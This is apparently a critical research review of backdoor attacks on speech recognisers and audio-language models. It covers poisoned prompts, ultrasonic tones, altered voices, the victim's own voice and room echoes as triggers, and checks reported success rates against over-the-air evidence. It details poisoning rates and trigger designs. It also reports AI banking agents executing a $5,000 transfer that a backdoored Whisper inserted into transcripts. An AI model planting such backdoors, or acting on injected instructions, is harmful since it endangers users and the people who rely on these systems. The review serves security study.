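The abstract gives attack success rates of "more than 98.2% and 81.0%" for digital and physical attacks. The digital figure is a minimum, since the lowest file result is 98.22%. Physical attacks sometimes fell below 81.0%, with live speech as low as 65.5% even with simulated echo in training. The 81.0% figure matches the 81.05% average of all 30 over-the-air results with echo and without added noise. Eighteen of those results come from replayed recordings, and the 12 live results average 71%.

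The abstract also says the trigger is more than 3.54 dB below the background noise. In their discussion, Zhang and colleagues give −3.54 dB for data poisoning and −7.71 dB for training outsourcing. Both triggers would be louder than any in the corresponding file experiments, where the loudest were at −10.6 and −28.9 dB. The discussion figures may describe triggers played over the air, but Zhang and colleagues don't say so, and they give no level for the live test.

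For training outsourcing, the trigger in the room can't have been as quiet as the file results suggest. The file trigger for the convolutional network is listed at −72.5 dB. In the office, which had 40.8 dB of background noise, this would be

40.8 − 72.5 = −31.7 dB

which is again quieter than the motion of air molecules. If the backdoor really responded to the trigger during live speech, the loudspeaker must have played it much louder than this. At −7.71 dB it would have about 3 million times the power.

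For data poisoning, the listed file level of −22.1 dB would correspond to about 19 dB in the same office, slightly quieter than rustling leaves on Microsoft's list. A network could in principle detect a sound that quiet. At −3.54 dB, the trigger would reach about 37 dB and have 44% of the noise's power.

People might hear a sound at that level. The ear separates frequencies, so a faint whistle can be obvious over a rumbling air conditioner with much more total power. Zhang and colleagues say they designed the trigger to stay below the noise at every frequency, which would help hide it, but their ratio compares only total power. They report no listening test, which would have been simple because three people were already sitting in the room while the trigger played.

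The file and over-the-air experiments don't together show that an inaudible trigger works in a room, because the triggers differed between them. The trigger for training outsourcing had to be louder over the air than its listed file level, and Zhang and colleagues added simulated echo to the triggers between the two sets of experiments. The over-the-air results are still better evidence of a physical threat than a perfect score on edited spectrograms, because the speech and the trigger mixed in the air.

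## TrojanWave and triggers for audio-language models

Zhang and colleagues designed their trigger in a spectrogram but turned it into sound before mixing it with speech. In *TrojanWave*, Hanif, Agro and colleagues (2025) use a trigger with two parts. One is a sound, and the other is a pattern that they multiply into the spectrogram.

TrojanWave targets PENGI, an audio-language model that classifies a recording by comparing it with written descriptions. An audio encoder computes an embedding of the recording, and a text encoder computes one for each description. The model picks the description whose embedding is closest in direction to the recording's.

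Prompt learning adapts such a model to a new task without changing its weights. The user trains only a small set of vectors, called a prompt, which the text encoder takes as input along with each class name. People can share prompts, so an attacker can publish one that contains a backdoor. Anyone who loads it into a clean copy of PENGI then has a backdoored classifier.

### Where the two parts go in

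The model receives

x′ = F(x + δₜ) ⊙ δₛ

The first part of the trigger, δₜ, is noise that lasts half as long as the recording and can reach a fifth of the maximum amplitude. The attacker adds it at a random position. The second part, δₛ, is a table of factors between 0.9 and 1.1. F computes the spectrogram, and ⊙ multiplies each entry by the matching factor in δₛ. Training adjusts the noise, the table and the prompt together so that the model gives triggered clips the target label and clean clips their own labels.

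Hanif and colleagues describe both parts as triggers in the waveform, but their equation applies the second part, δₛ, after the feature map. Their method feeds the edited spectrogram straight into the model without converting it back to audio, so δₛ is a feature-space trigger.

TrojanWave tests its attack on 11 public datasets, including musical instruments, environmental sounds, emotional speech and acoustic scenes. Each prompt was trained on 16 clips per class, with 5% of the clips poisoned. The attack succeeded 93.19% of the time on average, while average accuracy on clean clips fell from 76.20% to 73.42%. The reported success rates are consistent with a count that excludes clips already in the target class, which would otherwise inflate them.

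Removing either part of the trigger lowered the average success rate to less than half. These are the averages and some of the individual datasets:

| Dataset | Both parts | Noise only | Spectral part only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CREMA-D (emotional speech) | 100% | 100% | 29.20% |
| VocalSound (vocal sounds) | 97.19% | 80.15% | 37.02% |
| Beijing-Opera (instruments) | 100% | 66.67% | 8.33% |
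| RAVDESS (emotional speech) | 99.76% | 7.69% | 98.32% |
| TUT2017 (acoustic scenes) | 100% | 4.92% | 32.95% |
| Average of all 11 | 93.19% | 38.83% | 38.72% |

The noise alone was enough on CREMA-D, but PENGI classifies those recordings poorly. Even with a clean prompt, it identified the correct one of six emotions only 29.68% of the time. On RAVDESS, the spectral part produced almost all of the effect.

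An attacker who could supply only audio would therefore get an average attack success rate of 38.83% from this trigger. That figure probably understates how well a sound can work as a trigger, because Hanif and colleagues removed the parts at test time, after the prompt had apparently learned to rely on both. Their comparison with FlowMur, an earlier attack that trains a noise in the waveform and has no spectral part, is a better guide. In the same prompt-learning setup, FlowMur reached 88.48%, and a recorded whistle reached about 68%.

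A backdoored prompt can respond to an ordinary audio file, and most of the reported threat doesn't depend on editing the spectrogram. The full TrojanWave trigger did about 5 points better than FlowMur, but that advantage required a component that Hanif and colleagues never turned into sound.

### Grading the noise and the spectral part

An attacker can add the noise to existing audio, at least in a file. Its random position in training also suits playback in a room. But Hanif and colleagues report no test with a loudspeaker, and the noise is quiet, on average about 30 decibels below the recording. If someone spoke at 60 decibels, the noise would be at about 30, quieter than the background in the offices where Zhang and colleagues ran their tests. An attacker could turn it up, but that would make it easier to hear.

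The spectral part is harder to grade. It multiplies spectrogram entries by fixed factors, roughly as an equaliser does, but the factors also change from frame to frame. An editor could imitate that in a file. But training sets every factor separately, and nothing makes neighbouring factors similar, so overlapping frames and leakage would smooth out much of the finer pattern when the victim's software computed a new spectrogram. Editing could therefore produce the spectral part only approximately, and it's unclear how much of its effect would survive. Hanif and colleagues could have tested this by converting the triggered spectrograms to audio and back, then remeasuring the attack success rate.

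Adding a fixed sound can't produce the spectral part, because scaling an entry, like changing the volume, would require adding a copy of the recording's own sound. The table of factors also starts at the clip's first frame and covers the whole clip, so the attacker would have to know exactly when recording starts.

Hanif and colleagues don't specify whether the entries are energies or logarithms of energies. This matters because on a logarithmic scale, a 10% change to an entry at −60 decibels is 6 decibels, a fourfold change in energy. The average spectral distance they report between clean and triggered clips is only 0.12 decibels, which fits energies better.

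The paper calls the attack practical and gives a faint whistle, ambient noise and a short tone as examples of triggers. In one scenario, the sound of rain makes an emotion recogniser answer "neutral". Someone could play such sounds in a room, but the experiments don't use them as the trigger. The threat model gives the attacker control of the prompt and some training clips. Using δₛ also requires access to the victim's spectrograms during use, which neither the threat model nor the limitations section mentions.

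The proposed defence works on the prompt, so it doesn't depend on how the trigger enters. The user continues training the suspect prompt p′ on a few clean clips and minimises

classification error − λ · ‖p − p′‖²

The second term pushes the new prompt p away from the old one, and λ sets how strongly. The defence cut the average attack success rate from 93.19% to 15.79% and raised clean accuracy to 77.31%. It barely changed the accuracy of clean prompts, so users can apply it without knowing whether a prompt contains a backdoor. But the backdoor still fired for 70.19% of triggered clips on RAVDESS and 52.63% on SESA, a set of surveillance sounds. The defence also needs clips that the attacker hasn't poisoned.

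### Changing the voice or the background

In these experiments, PENGI chooses from a list of labels, but many audio-language models answer spoken questions in free text. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden in the Noise*, planted backdoors in three such models, Qwen2-Audio, Qwen2.5-Omni and MiniCPM-o. The backdoored models refuse harmful spoken requests, such as a question about how to break into a database, unless the trigger is present. Lin and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data, which came from their own collection of 2,000 items, and applied every trigger to the raw audio.

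The table gives averages over the three models. The third column shows success after the audio had passed through a voice activity detector, a program that keeps the parts of a recording containing speech.

| Trigger | Attack success rate | After the voice activity detector | How an attacker could produce it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Speech rate | 100% | 83.3% | Edit a recording, or perhaps speak at that pace |
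| Emotion | 100% | 76.3% | Edit a recording, or perhaps act the emotion |
| Background noise | 88.7% | 1.3% | Mix noise with anyone's speech |
| Accent | 51.1% | 41.7% | Edit a recording, or perhaps imitate the accent |
| Volume | 4.9% | 4.5% | Change the volume of a recording, or speak louder or more softly |

Volume is the easiest of these changes to produce physically, but the models hardly learned to respond to it, so a trigger can be a real sound and still be useless to an attacker. Lin and colleagues conclude that current audio encoders are not very sensitive to volume.

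The noise trigger is the only one that can clearly be produced by adding a sound to speech. Anger or joy changes the pitch and timing of the words themselves, so one fixed sound can't add it to everyone's speech, although Lin and colleagues also describe emotion as a quiet signal added to the voice. The voice activity detector almost completely stopped the noise trigger. If the detector only cut out gaps between words, the models must have relied mainly on noise in those gaps.

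Having to edit the recording is less of an obstacle here than in an attack on someone else's speech, because the person who wants the harmful answer also makes the request and can upload an edited file. They might also be able to activate the backdoor live by talking fast. However, Lin and colleagues changed the speed with software and report no over-the-air test. People who talk fast also run their words together, so the model may not react the same way to them.

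A trigger that people can produce naturally may also fire by accident. Krčo and colleagues used one person's ordinary voice as the trigger and planted it in Whisper and two sizes of Qwen2.5-Omni. It fired for 77.4% of that person's clips in the smaller Qwen model and 92.4% in the larger. But on FLEURS, a speech benchmark not used in training, it also fired for 26% and 19% of other people's clips, respectively, with large differences between training runs. Whisper had no false alarms on the same benchmark.

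### A click that travels through the model

Models that answer in text usually have three parts: an audio encoder, a language model, and a connector that converts the encoder's output into a form the language model can read. In *Where Do Backdoors Live?*, Fortier, Thebaud and colleagues (2025) followed one trigger through all three parts to find out which ones learn a backdoor. They trained a system made from the WavLM encoder and TinyLlama, a small language model, to transcribe speech and identify the speaker's emotion, gender and age.

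The trigger is the click of a typewriter key, which lasts 220 milliseconds and is about as loud as the speech. Fortier and colleagues mixed it into recordings at random positions. When all three parts were trained on poisoned data, the attack success rate was between 93.7% and 99.2%, depending on the task. Results with three other encoders were mixed, and the lowest success rate was 51.8%, for age prediction with wav2vec 2.0.

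For speech recognition, the attack replaced the whole transcript with "This is a malicious sentence." A single click was not enough, so Fortier and colleagues had to repeat it every 0.75 to 1.5 seconds throughout the recording. According to them, one click can't change words far away from it. An emotion label describes the whole clip, so a single click was enough, and repeating it lowered the success rate by about 10%.

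The attack in *GhostWord* (2026) aims to change only one word and uses a single trigger of about 400 milliseconds. During training, software finds where the word occurs and overlays the trigger on it. In a room, the attacker would probably have to play the sound just as the victim says the word. Repeated clicks don't need such precise timing, but the attacker has to keep playing them for as long as the victim talks.

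Fortier and colleagues then varied which parts they trained on poisoned data. In the middle three rows, they took the other two parts from a clean system and kept them fixed.

| Parts trained on poisoned data | Success, transcription | Success, emotion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All three | 99.2% | 93.7% |
| Encoder only | 95.9% | 90.1% |
| Connector only | 59.0% | 85.3% |
| Language model only | 0% | 57.1% |
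| All three, then a new connector and language model trained on clean data | 0% | 63.5% |

The click barely changed the embedding in a clean system. Even so, when a connector trained on poisoned data was used with a clean encoder, the click activated the backdoor in most cases. An attacker therefore doesn't need to add a trigger to the embedding directly, because an ordinary encoder already preserves enough of the sound to activate the backdoor.

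Training the encoder on poisoned data made the trace much larger. For transcription, the similarity between embeddings with and without the clicks fell from almost 1 to 0.62. But when Fortier and colleagues kept this encoder and trained a new connector on clean data, the connector's output was nearly the same with and without the clicks, and the transcription backdoor stopped working. The emotion backdoor partly survived, with a success rate of 63.5%. When they reused only a poisoned connector or language model, its success rate was 17% to 19%, about what random guessing among six emotions would give.

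The click can be produced by adding it to existing sound, and any loudspeaker can play something like it. But Fortier and colleagues report no over-the-air test, so it's unknown whether the click would still activate the backdoor after passing through a room. It is also unclear whether a nearby typewriter or keyboard would activate it.

### Triggers in audio tokens and encoder outputs

The most direct feature-space attack on these models would overwrite some of the audio tokens or embedding vectors that the language model reads. As of December 2026, no published backdoor attack appears to put its trigger in discrete audio tokens. The backdoor section of *A Survey of Large Audio Language Models* (2026) instead describes triggers in the audio input, such as frequency patterns and background noises. This gap matters little for judging physical threats, because most embedding edits don't correspond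 to any sound and most codecs don't reliably preserve edited tokens.

The nearest match among recent attacks, *Pmeta-TLA* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026), edits an embedding but gives the victim audio. It uses a speech encoder and decoder to give part of an utterance another person's timbre, frame by frame. Huang and colleagues use the resulting natural-sounding speech to poison models that recognise spoken keywords. As with Zhang and colleagues' stripes, the attacker designs the trigger in one representation and inserts it in another. An attacker can produce the trigger by editing a recording, and Huang and colleagues assume one who can break into a speech service and alter its customers' recordings.

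Other attackers aim for a chosen embedding by changing either the sound or the encoder. Ziv, Lapid and Sipper (2025), in *Breaking Audio Large Language Models by Attacking Only the Encoder*, trained a single perturbation that steers the encoder's output towards a target for many recordings and speakers. They report consistently high success against Qwen2-Audio with little audible distortion. That model had no backdoor, so one perturbation can push an ordinary encoder in a direction useful to the attacker, even if it can't produce an arbitrary set of vectors. Yun and colleagues instead train the encoder to turn an ordinary noise into the vector they want.

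Such attacks can be tested in a room. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2026), in *Attacker’s Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, played adversarial noise through the air while people were using audio-language models, and it made the models' answers significantly worse. These models, too, had no backdoor. An attacker who can also train the model to recognise the noise should have an easier task.

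## Ultrasonic tones and altered voices: valid audio files that may not be producible in a room

A trigger in an audio file always has a matching waveform, unlike many feature-space triggers, but it may still be useless in a room. The victim's device may discard the frequencies that contain it, or the trigger may be a change to the speech itself, which no loudspeaker can make while someone else is talking.

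### A tone that needs a high sampling rate

Koffas and colleagues use a pure tone at 21 kHz, slightly above the range of human hearing. This is just below 22.05 kHz, the highest frequency that a file with 44,100 samples per second can hold. The original clips have 16,000 samples per second, so they can only hold frequencies up to 8 kHz.

At 16,000 samples per second, a 21 kHz tone completes exactly one more cycle between samples than a 5 kHz tone does, so the two produce identical samples:

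sin(2π · 21,000 · n / 16,000) = sin(2π · 5,000 · n / 16,000)

To prevent such false tones, recorders and conversion software filter out frequencies above half the sampling rate before they sample. This filter removes practically all of the 21 kHz tone.

This rules the tone out for many speech systems. *Inaudible Voice Commands* (2017) lists Sphinx among many recognisers that keep only frequencies below 8 kHz, and HuBERT has the same limit because it takes 16,000 samples per second. Koffas and colleagues acknowledge that this rate is usually preferred for speech recognition, but point out that popular transcription services accept higher ones. Such a service may still convert a 44.1 kHz file to 16 kHz before passing it to the model.

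Raising the sampling rate probably also made the tone easier to learn. The conversion can't restore frequencies that the original clips lacked, so every clean clip was almost silent above 8 kHz. If the 40 mel bands reach up to 22.05 kHz, the tone lies only in the top band, which starts at about 18.5 kHz. Adding a sound normally changes the MFCCs by amounts that depend on the speech. Here the band was nearly empty whatever the speaker said, so the tone changed the MFCCs almost identically in every clip. Speech recorded at 44.1 kHz would contain hiss and some speech sounds in this range.

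In audio files, 200 poisoned clips gave an attack success rate close to 100% on both convolutional networks, even with a tone lasting only 20 milliseconds. Longer tones worked well with as few as 20 poisoned clips. Splitting a short tone into five bursts spread over the clip gave a success rate of more than 99% with less than 0.5% of the training data poisoned. A recurrent network, which processes the frames in order, was harder to attack.

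In *Towards Stealthy Backdoor Attacks against Speech Recognition via Elements of Sound*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2023) reproduced the attack by adding a tenth of a second of the tone to 1% of the training clips. It succeeded 95.3% to 99.3% of the time across four networks and two versions of the dataset, so the result for audio files doesn't depend on one laboratory or architecture.

### What the phone test measured

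Koffas and colleagues also installed a backdoored network on an Android phone. They modified an example app that listens for ten words in one-second recordings and displays any word the network gives a probability of at least 50%. They played the tone from a laptop and from inexpensive home-cinema speakers, with the phone at four distances up to 1.5 metres, and ran each test 15 times.

In one experiment the room was silent apart from the tone. In the other, someone spoke the nine words other than "off" while the tone played. The backdoor fired reliably only in silence. The tone from the laptop worked well only when the phone was right beside it. With the home-cinema speakers, the attack success rate stayed above 80% up to 1 metre. The paper's list of findings extends the range to 1.5 metres, but without a success rate for that distance.

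The file experiments tested whether the tone could override a spoken word. When the tone was played in a room, it mostly couldn't. Koffas and colleagues attribute this to the tone being quieter than the speech, but speech has little energy at 21 kHz, so it can't have masked the tone. The tone probably reached the microphone too weakly to outweigh the network's evidence for the spoken word.

A tone that works only in silence acts as an inaudible command. This could still be a threat if the command is harmful, but it is a different attack from changing what the victim says. The silent test also needs a control, because the network had to output one of ten words even when nobody had spoken, and Koffas and colleagues don't report how often the app displayed "off" without the tone.

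They used a spectrum analyser app to confirm that the laptop could play 21 kHz and the phone could record it, but other phones may not be able to record it. Android's *7.8. Audio*, part of the requirements for phone makers, defines near-ultrasound as 18.5 to 20 kHz, which excludes the tone. Even in that band, the microphone requirements apply only to phones that declare support for near-ultrasound. A newer version of the document allows a supporting phone's loudspeaker to be 40 decibels weaker in that band than at 2 kHz, which is a hundredth of the amplitude.

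Whether a phone records the tone depends as much on the app as on the microphone. Android's *5.4. Audio Recording* requires phones with a microphone to let apps record at several rates, including 16 and 44.1 kHz, so the same phone can pick up the tone in one app and filter it out in another. This fits the result of Chen and colleagues, whose reproduction of the tone was much less successful over the air.

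Some inaudible triggers can still reach a model that reads only low frequencies. A microphone's output contains a small component proportional to the square of the incoming sound. When two tones arrive together, the square includes their product:

2 cos(2πf₁t) · cos(2πf₂t) = cos(2π(f₁ − f₂)t) + cos(2π(f₁ + f₂)t)

Tones at 40 and 41 kHz therefore leave a weak tone at 1 kHz. It arises inside the microphone, before sampling, so the filter doesn't remove it. *Inaudible Voice Commands* uses this effect to send whole spoken commands as ultrasound.

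*Hidden in Plain Sound* (2024) describes a similar backdoor attack by Zheng and colleagues. The poisoned training clips contain the sound that a microphone picks up from the ultrasound, so the trigger in the files is not ultrasonic. Koffas and colleagues chose not to use this effect. The effect requires a loudspeaker that can play higher frequencies than ordinary audio equipment can, since shifting speech of up to 8 kHz completely out of hearing range takes frequencies of at least 28 kHz.

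### Raising the pitch or replacing the voice

A trigger at ordinary speech frequencies survives a 16 kHz sampling rate. Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *PBSM*, raise the pitch of a whole recording by five semitones, which multiplies its frequencies by

2^(5/12) ≈ 1.33

They then add a loud signal lasting only milliseconds next to the loudest part of the speech, which makes the signal harder to notice, an effect called masking. None of their 20 volunteers noticed the signal, and 19 found the altered speech natural and intelligible. With less than 1% of the training data poisoned, the attack succeeded close to 90% of the time on average across three networks.

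*VSVC* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) instead uses voice conversion, in which a neural network keeps the words of a recording but replaces the speaker's timbre with that of a chosen person. The attack succeeded about 97% of the time across four networks, again with less than 1% of the training data poisoned. This rate excludes clips of the target word.

The 2023 paper tested both triggers on four networks, with 1% of the clips poisoned. The ranges below cover the four networks, and the last column gives averages for recordings played in a room.

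| Trigger | Files, 10 words | Files, 30 words | Played through a loudspeaker |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raised pitch and loud signal | 90.1–95.8% | 92.5–96.6% | 53% |
| Converted voice | 92.3–99.6% | 93.0–98.0% | 80% |
| Raised pitch alone | 73.1–85.7% | Not reported | Not reported |

An attacker can produce all of these triggers by editing a recording, but can't change a live voice in the same way by adding a sound. A voice with a pitch of 120 Hz has energy at 120, 240, 360 Hz and so on. Raising the pitch by five semitones moves that energy to about 160, 320, 480 Hz and so on. A loudspeaker could add the new frequencies but couldn't reliably cancel the old ones, so the microphone would pick up both sets. Replacing the timbre of live speech is difficult for the same reason.

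A loudspeaker could play the short loud signal, but the attacker would have to predict when the victim's speech would be loudest. In *PBSM*, Cai and colleagues found that the signal alone worked well against a convolutional network but was almost useless against one with a recurrent layer when they poisoned less than 1% of the data.

Other changes to the whole voice have the same limit. In *Imperceptible Rhythm Backdoor Attacks*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2024) change the rhythm of speech by stretching or squeezing parts of its mel spectrogram, then turn the spectrogram back into sound with a neural vocoder. In *EmoBack*, Schoof, Koffas and colleagues (2024) use emotional prosody, the way a voice expresses feelings through pitch and rhythm, as a trigger for speaker identification.

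### When the attacker supplies the speech

These objections apply when the attacker can only add sound to the victim's speech, as in Yun and colleagues' threat model. An attacker who supplies the speech can edit a recording in advance and play it.

In 2023, Cai and colleagues played altered recordings from computer speakers at about the volume of conversation and recorded them with a smartphone half a metre away. The converted voice still worked as a trigger in 80% of the recordings on average. The raised pitch combined with a loud signal worked in only 53%. They attribute this mostly to the recording device, which may not have captured the high-pitched signal well.

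That explanation may be incomplete, because the room may also have weakened the pitch change. In a file test on one of the four networks, the same kind of backdoor fired for 65% of ten-word clips with the raised pitch but no loud signal. That figure isn't directly comparable with the 53%, which is an average over all four networks.

Playing the desired word to a word recogniser would be simpler than using the trigger, as was also true in Zhang and colleagues' replay test. The trigger is more useful against a system that would reject the attacker's ordinary speech, such as speaker verification, which checks whether a voice belongs to an authorised person. The person asking for access supplies the speech, so an attacker can prepare it.

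*MasterKey* (2023) demonstrates a backdoor against speaker verification over the air and through a telephone line. The attack succeeded 100% of the time with 15% of the training data poisoned, and about 50% of the time with 3%. A 21 kHz tone couldn't pass through an ordinary telephone channel, which carries roughly 300 to 3,400 Hz.

The attacker may also have to speak without any equipment, as Chen and colleagues assume, because playing sounds from a device could attract attention. Such an attacker could try to activate the pitch backdoor by speaking in a higher voice, but this might not match the software's effect. Cai and colleagues' method multiplies all frequencies, including the resonances of the vocal tract, which stay roughly the same when a person raises their pitch.

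The accuracy on clean clips also suggests that the networks learned more than high pitch. Some of the many people who recorded Speech Commands have naturally high voices. If any high voice set off the backdoor, accuracy on clean clips should have fallen noticeably, but it fell by less than one percentage point. The networks may have learned an unusual combination of pitch and resonance, or traces of the editing software. Cai and colleagues didn't test people who deliberately raised their voices.

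The voice-conversion trigger may be simpler to produce live. Cai and colleagues suggest that the chosen voice could be the attacker's own, so the attacker might only need to speak. But their networks could have learned traces of the conversion software instead of the voice. When the researchers assigned three converted voices to three different labels, the backdoors worked for 92.8% to 97.8% of the clips, depending on the network. The networks must therefore have learned differences between the three conversions, so traces of the software are probably not the whole explanation. Testing unconverted recordings of those people would have shown whether their natural voices were enough to trigger the backdoors.

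### The victim's own voice as the trigger

Krčo and colleagues ran such a test in *You Are the Trigger*, although their attack uses the victim's voice and the attacker is absent. They built the backdoor in two stages:

1. They trained Whisper on 251 speakers to transcribe speech and identify who was speaking. The network minimised the transcription error plus 0.3 times the identification error. They then removed the layer that names the speaker.
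2. They trained it on clips of the target person labelled "I am hacked", mixed with correctly transcribed speech from other people.

Their main target was the actor Judi Dench. In the second stage, they used two minutes of real recordings and 18 minutes of speech from a voice-cloning program. The test used only real recordings, from sessions not used in training, so the 90.2% success rate can't come only from traces of cloning software.

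The attack worked even better on Parakeet, a transcription model from NVIDIA, with 97.0% success and no false alarms on the test clips of other people. It was less reliable for four other actors, with average success on Whisper ranging from 49.9% to 67.7%. For one of them, success varied widely between training runs. Similar voices can also set off the backdoor. For the actor Naomi Watts, it fired on 10.9% of clips from the 16 people whose voices were closest to hers.

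The trigger is a property of the victim's own speech, so the attacker has no added sound to reproduce through a loudspeaker or synchronise with the speech. Transcription doesn't require identifying the speaker, but a transcription model's encoder still keeps much of the information needed to do so. A linear classifier using only the output of Whisper's final encoder layer distinguished the target from other speakers with about 98% accuracy. Training only has to connect this existing information to the attacker's chosen output.

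Krčo and colleagues tested recorded files, not live speech in a room. This matters less here than for a 21 kHz tone, because every test clip came from a person speaking into a microphone. When they artificially degraded the files, success fell to 81.4% with background noise 10 decibels below the speech and to 83.5% with moderate echo. Restricting the audio to telephone frequencies lowered success to 53.2%, with very large differences between training runs, so even a natural voice can lose its effect when the system discards too much of the frequency range.

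The attacker gives up control over timing, since the backdoor can fire whenever the target speaks. This matters less when one success is enough. In another experiment, 93.2% of the target's transcripts contained an instruction to transfer $5,000 that the backdoored Whisper had added. When Krčo and colleagues gave such transcripts to AI agents in a simulated bank, the agents carried out the transfer in 47.9% to 82.3% of cases, depending on the agent. Making Whisper reverse the meaning of what the target said was harder and worked 35% of the time.

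The attacker also needs more control over training than someone who only contributes recordings. An owner might notice the side effects, because Whisper's word error rate on the FLEURS benchmark rose from 6.69% to 13.24%. For two of the target speakers, Krčo and colleagues continued training the backdoored Whisper on clean speech, and the attack's success rate fell to 2.3% or less. The backdoor in the smaller Qwen model was more persistent, and its average success rate fell from 46% to about 32% after the model was trained on one collection of unrelated speech.

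### Who speaks, and which frequencies the model receives

The same trigger can be practical for one attacker and impossible for another, depending on whether the attacker can only add sound, supplies all the speech, or relies on the victim's natural voice. The sampling rate also limits which sounds can reach the model.

| Trigger | The victim speaks | The attacker speaks or plays a recording |
| --- | --- | --- |
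| 21 kHz tone, model reads 44.1 kHz audio | Can be added to speech, but worked reliably only in silence in the phone test | Possible if the loudspeaker and microphone reproduce the tone |
| 21 kHz tone, model reads 16 kHz audio | Filtered out | Filtered out |
| Raised pitch and loud signal | The pitch change can't be added to the victim's voice | Works in some recordings played aloud; untested with a deliberately raised voice |
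| Converted voice | Can't be added to the victim's voice | Works in most recordings played aloud; might need no conversion if the chosen voice is the attacker's own |
| One person's natural voice | Needs no added sound if the victim is that person | Should work if the attacker is that person or plays a good recording of them |

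## TrojanRoom: the echo of a room as the trigger

A room can act as a trigger without any added sound, just as one person's natural voice can. In TrojanRoom, an attack by Chen and colleagues, the attacker speaks in a particular room, and the room's echo activates the backdoor. Chen and colleagues also played four earlier kinds of waveform trigger in the same rooms, a comparison few other papers offer.

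### What a room does to a trigger

Chen and colleagues model a room's effect on triggered speech as

received sound = h ∗ T(x) + n

where, as before, h is the room impulse response and n is noise. For any sound y, the convolution is

(h ∗ y)(t) = Σₘ h(m) · y(t − m)

so h(m) is the strength of the copy that arrives m samples late. If the trigger is a fixed sound d mixed with the speech, the microphone picks up

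h ∗ x + h ∗ d + n

A network trained on files has learned to respond to d, but now receives h ∗ d. The echo lengthens the trigger by an amount that depends on the reverberation time, the time a sound takes to fall by 60 decibels, to a millionth of its energy. This was between 0.56 and 1.97 seconds in the five rooms Chen and colleagues used. With a reverberation time of 1.29 seconds, the echo of a short trigger has fallen by only about 9 decibels 200 milliseconds after the trigger stops.

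The delayed copies also strengthen some frequencies and cancel others. The echo of the speech fills pauses that were silent in the file, and noise covers the weakest parts of the trigger. Chen and colleagues add distortion in the equipment as another cause, which is not in the equation.

Some triggers should survive a room's echo fairly well. A steady tone keeps its frequency, and the room changes only its strength and phase and makes its start and end more gradual. The echo does the most damage when the network relies on finer details of the trigger, and training on files without echo does nothing to prevent that.

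### Using the echo itself

Chen and colleagues avoid the mismatch by making the echo the trigger:

T(x) = h ∗ x

TrojanRoom convolves some training clips with the room's impulse response h and gives them the target label. When the attacker later speaks in that room, the microphone picks up h ∗ x + n, where x is the speech and n is noise. Apart from the noise, this matches those training clips.

An echo can work as a trigger because part of its effect is the same for every word. After a sound stops, its level falls by 0.6/R decibels per frame, where R is the room's reverberation time in seconds and frames start 10 milliseconds apart. That is about 1.1 decibels per frame in the least reverberant of the five rooms and 0.3 in the most reverberant. A network could learn this rate of decay, or which frequencies the room strengthens. Chen and colleagues don't establish which their networks used.

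The researchers first tried the idea in a meeting room of 6 by 5.5 metres. They played a rising tone through a loudspeaker 1.5 metres from a microphone and calculated the room's impulse response from the recording. They used this response to poison 10% of the training data for two networks, one that recognises ten words and one that recognises 100 speakers. When they played test recordings in the same room, the backdoors activated more than 98% of the time. On clean recordings, the two networks' accuracy was within 2.5 percentage points of that of networks without a backdoor.

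However, Chen and colleagues recorded the clean clips with the loudspeaker only 20 centimetres from the microphone. At that distance the direct sound is about 17 decibels stronger relative to the echo, so the clean clips contained almost no echo. The experiment therefore shows that the networks could distinguish reverberant speech from dry speech, but not that they recognised this particular room. A legitimate user speaking from 1.5 metres away would also have set off the backdoor. Chen and colleagues list this among the problems they had to solve.

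### Six models in five rooms

The full attack has two safeguards against such false alarms. Chen and colleagues poison only one source class, a word or speaker outside the set the model is supposed to recognise. They also add echoes from other rooms to the ordinary training speech, so echo alone doesn't indicate the target label. The backdoor should then fire only for the source class in the right room.

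TrojanRoom assumes that the attacker can't measure the room's echo with equipment. The attacker estimates the room's dimensions, its wall materials and the positions of the speaker and microphone, and a generative network produces matching impulse responses. In each of the five rooms, the reverberation time of these artificial echoes was within 0.1 seconds of the real one on average.

The table gives results over the air, averaged over the five rooms. Each range covers three models.

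| Task | Accuracy without backdoor | Accuracy with backdoor | Attack success rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 words | 83.6–93.0% | 81.5–90.5% | 92.9–94.5% |
| 35 words | 79.0–93.1% | 78.5–91.2% | 93.5–98.5% |
| 100 speakers | 91.9–97.3% | 90.9–96.6% | 97.4–100% |
| 250 speakers | 88.3–94.0% | 87.5–95.3% | 100% |

No model lost more than 2.7 percentage points of accuracy. But the attack worked well only when at least 5% to 6% of the training set was poisoned. Less than 1% was enough for the ultrasonic tone and the altered voices when those triggers were in audio files.

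A test across rooms indicates that the networks learned something about the particular room. The success rates alone don't show this, because a network could simply have learned to give the target label to the source class. Chen and colleagues measured the echoes of five more rooms, each similar to one of the original five, and used a computer to add them to recordings. The word backdoor fired 89% to 97.5% of the time in the room it was trained for, 37% to 69% in the similar room, and about 19% on average in the other rooms. For the speaker backdoor, the figures were 93% to 100%, 42% to 92% and about 14%.

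The access the attack requires is less clear. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can only change the training data, but they add the poisoned echoes during data augmentation, when developers add noise and echoes to make a model more robust. Someone who publishes a dataset can include clips that already contain the echo, but the developer's software may then add the echo of another room. An attacker who works for the developer or runs the training service could prevent that.

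### Earlier triggers in the same rooms

Chen and colleagues reproduced four earlier attacks, all of which had succeeded about 99% of the time with audio files. They also tested a version of their own attack with echoes from random rooms.

| Trigger | Position in the clip | Attack success rate over the air | Accuracy on clean speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 kHz tone, 500 milliseconds | End | Much lower than in files | High |
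| 21 kHz tone, 250 milliseconds | End | Much lower than in files | High |
| Background noise, 200 milliseconds | Beginning | "Satisfactory" | Clearly lower on two of the six models |
| Optimised perturbation, 200 milliseconds | Random | 35–98% | No problem reported |
| Echo of a random room | Whole clip | Poor | No problem reported |
| Artificial echo of the right room | Whole clip | 92–100% | Down by less than 3 points |

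The 21 kHz tone is far above the 8 kHz limit of most speech models, and the microphones Chen and colleagues list are rated only up to 20 kHz.

Neither limit affects a 1 kHz tone. Its position may be the problem. The example clips grow longer by the length of the trigger, which suggests that the tone follows the speech instead of overlapping it. If so, no speech overlaps the tone in a file, but in a room with a reverberation time of 1.29 seconds, the echo of the last word falls by only 23 decibels while the tone plays. The *TrojanRoom* demonstration page also describes the tone as low-volume.

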